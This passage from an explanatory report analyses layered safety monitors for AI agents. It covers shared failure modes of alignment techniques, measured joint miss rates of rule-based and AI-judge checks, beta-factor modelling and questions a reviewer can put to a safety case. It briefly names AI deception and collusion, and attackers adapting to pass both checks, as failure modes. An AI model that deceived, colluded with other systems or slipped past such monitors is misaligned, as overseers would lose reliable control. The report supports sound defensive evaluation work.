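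| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques share five failure modes, so Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries a high risk. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, the danger that systems generalise badly from safety training, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. The two might therefore work well together, if developers can combine them.

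Dung and Mai still consider layering better than searching for one perfect technique, because no known technique is reliable enough on its own. They advise favouring techniques that fail under different conditions, even if these fail more often. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve in case conditions change.

The analysis can help identify which combinations to investigate, but it can't supply a joint failure rate. Two techniques that share five failure modes may rarely fail together if those modes are rare, and techniques with no listed failure mode in common may both be vulnerable to something missing from the list. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that systems trained this way may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory and expect it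 to change with later evidence.

The designer of a security stack could make a similar table before testing, with conditions such as missing context, encoded text and unfamiliar languages. Unlike Dung and Mai, the designer could then run the checks and count the joint misses. Yang similarly recommends choosing checks that use different methods, then measuring the assembled stack.

### What a multiplied figure assumes

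Multiplying two miss rates to describe a working product takes six things for granted:

| Assumption | How it can fail | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss rates describe the same inputs, and every input reaches both checks | The rules pass only doubtful actions to the judge | Follow a sample of real inputs through the product |
| Each check has its own evidence of the attack | Both read an installation command, but neither reads the package | List everything each check receives |
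| No common cause disables both | One outage or one configuration mistake turns both off | Switch off shared services and see what still works |
| Neither check influences the other | The judge accepts a false assurance from an analyser | Compare its verdicts with and without the other check's findings |
| Attackers don't adapt | Someone finds one input that passes both checks and reuses it | Attack the assembled stack |
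| Versions stay the same | A vendor replaces the model behind the judge | Log which version answered each call |

The product of the miss rates is correct whenever the misses are independent on the inputs in question, whatever the reason. Yang's rules and judges read the same text, yet Yang detected no correlation between their misses. A stack that fails one of the conditions in the table may therefore still come close to the product, but the team would have to measure the layers' misses together to know.

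### Claims that don't need independence

A team can instead make the kind of claim that Yang's test on agent actions supports for the rules and the Opus judge. On the lenient count, the rules missed 13.4% of 560 harmful actions, Opus missed 10.5%, and seven actions got past both.

| Basis for the claim | Joint miss rate | Joint misses per 10,000 similar attacks | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
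| Multiplying the two miss rates | 1.4% | about 140 | Independence |
| Joint misses observed | 1.25% | 125 | Both checks' verdicts on the same actions |
| Upper end of the 95% interval for that rate | 2.6% | about 260 | The same, plus a representative sample |
| Lower miss rate in each collection | at most 5.4% | about 540 | Separate results for each collection, and a known mix |
| Lower miss rate overall | at most 10.5% | about 1,050 | Only Opus's miss rate |

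The joint miss rate predicted by multiplication is close to the observed rate, but the data are also compatible with a rate nearly twice the prediction. A cautious team would therefore claim 2.6%. That figure doesn't depend on why the checks missed the same actions, but it assumes that the 560 actions are a random sample of the attacks in question.

A team that has only separate test results for each check can claim that the pair misses at most 10.5%, not that it misses 2.6%, because a pair never misses more than its better check does alone. The 10.5% limit is exact for these 560 actions. For further actions of the same kind, Opus's miss rate is an estimate, and the upper end of its 95% interval is about 13.4%.

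Separate results for each type of attack can lower the limit without any joint measurement. In Yang's test, the rules missed 8 harmful actions in the tuning collection, 21 in the patched collection and 46 in the unfamiliar collection, where the published figures imply that Opus missed only one. The pair therefore can't have missed more than 8 + 21 + 1 = 30 actions, or 5.4%. This is about half the overall limit, because each check missed fewer actions than the other in at least one collection.

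In each of the three collections, the same figures show that at least one of the two checks missed no more than 6.2% of the harmful actions, so no mix of the collections could raise the pair's miss rate above 6.2%, apart from sampling error. This limit would still apply if one type of attack became more common, but it might not if an attacker adapted.

### The beta factor

Ee and colleagues describe a 1961 accident in which a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the aircraft's break-up made two others ineffective, leaving a single low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation. Multiplying the failure rates of the four mechanisms would have given a poor estimate of the risk, because the same event defeated three of them.

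The *beta factor* (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also makes the others fail. For two checks that each miss a share p of attacks:

joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the shared misses, which get past both checks together. The second is the remaining misses, which the model treats as independent. If 10% of misses are shared, the results are:

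| Each check misses | Product | With 10% of misses shared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 101 |

Lowering both checks' miss rates from 10% to 0.1% reduces their product by a factor of 10,000, but reduces the joint miss rate by a factor of only about 180. With good checks, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared misses. When two checks have the same low miss rate, β is almost equal to φ, so this also shows why a small correlation matters so much.

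If all the layers in the ten-layer example share 10% of their failures (a beta factor of 0.1), the probability that they all fail rises from one in ten billion to about 1%. This is a tenth of the failure rate of one layer, so layering still helps. But three such layers would lower the probability to 1.07%, and the other seven reduce it only slightly further.

Choosing a value for β is difficult. Opus and Haiku each missed 59 of Yang's 560 harmful actions, including 29 that both missed. A β of about 46% reproduces that overlap, but some of it may arise because certain actions are harder to catch, rather than from a common cause. Better checks produce fewer joint misses from which to estimate β. If two checks each miss 0.1% of attacks and share 10% of those misses, a test of 10,000 attacks will contain only about one joint miss. Nuclear engineers have the same problem, so they pool operating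 records from many plants.

Using different methods should lower β, but nobody has a general rule for how different they must be. The IAEA reports that even in nuclear power, countries have not agreed on how much diversity is adequate for the backup systems that trigger a reactor's protections. A team without good data can calculate the joint miss rate for several values of β and check whether its conclusion still holds.

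### A model claim and how to question it

The International AI Safety Report uses the term *safety case* for an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A joint miss rate can be part of that evidence if the claim includes enough detail for a reader to judge where it applies. For Yang's rules and Opus, it might read:

> AgentTrust's 174 default rules and a Claude Opus judge both missed the same seven of 560 agent actions labelled harmful enough to block (1.25%, 95% interval 0.5% to 2.6%). A miss means "allow" or "warn", and counting "review" as a miss doesn't change the total. The AgentTrust project built the collections the actions came from and had used 473 of the actions to write or revise the rules. An independent annotator confirmed the labels of the other 87. Opus 5 judged 279 of the actions and Opus 4.8 judged 281. Together, the rules and the judge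 flagged at least 32 of 379 harmless actions (8%). Nobody adapted the actions to the checks. These results, which Yang published in October 2026, don't establish that the checks fail independently.

A reviewer deciding whether to rely on this claim for a real system should ask:

- Will the system handle similar actions? A team whose agents do work like that in the unfamiliar collection would depend mostly on the judge.
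- How many distinct attacks do the 560 actions contain? If many are variants of each other, the interval is too narrow.
- Did someone choose this pair after seeing the results? On the strict count, it had the fewest joint misses of Yang's ten pairs, so a new test would probably give a somewhat worse result.
- Which versions run now, and would anyone notice a change? The claim gives a publication date, but the reviewer also needs to know when the judge gave its verdicts.
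- Does every action reach both checks, and what happens when one is unavailable? The IAEA doesn't accept the existence of several levels as a reason to keep operating without one of them. If the judge goes offline and the agent carries on, the rules alone miss 13.4%.
- Has anyone attacked both checks together, and with how much effort?
- How many missed attacks are acceptable? With 1,000 similar attacks a month, a joint miss rate of 1.25% lets through about 13, and 2.6% lets through 26. AI developers' safety frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation and nuclear power, so the team may have to set its own.
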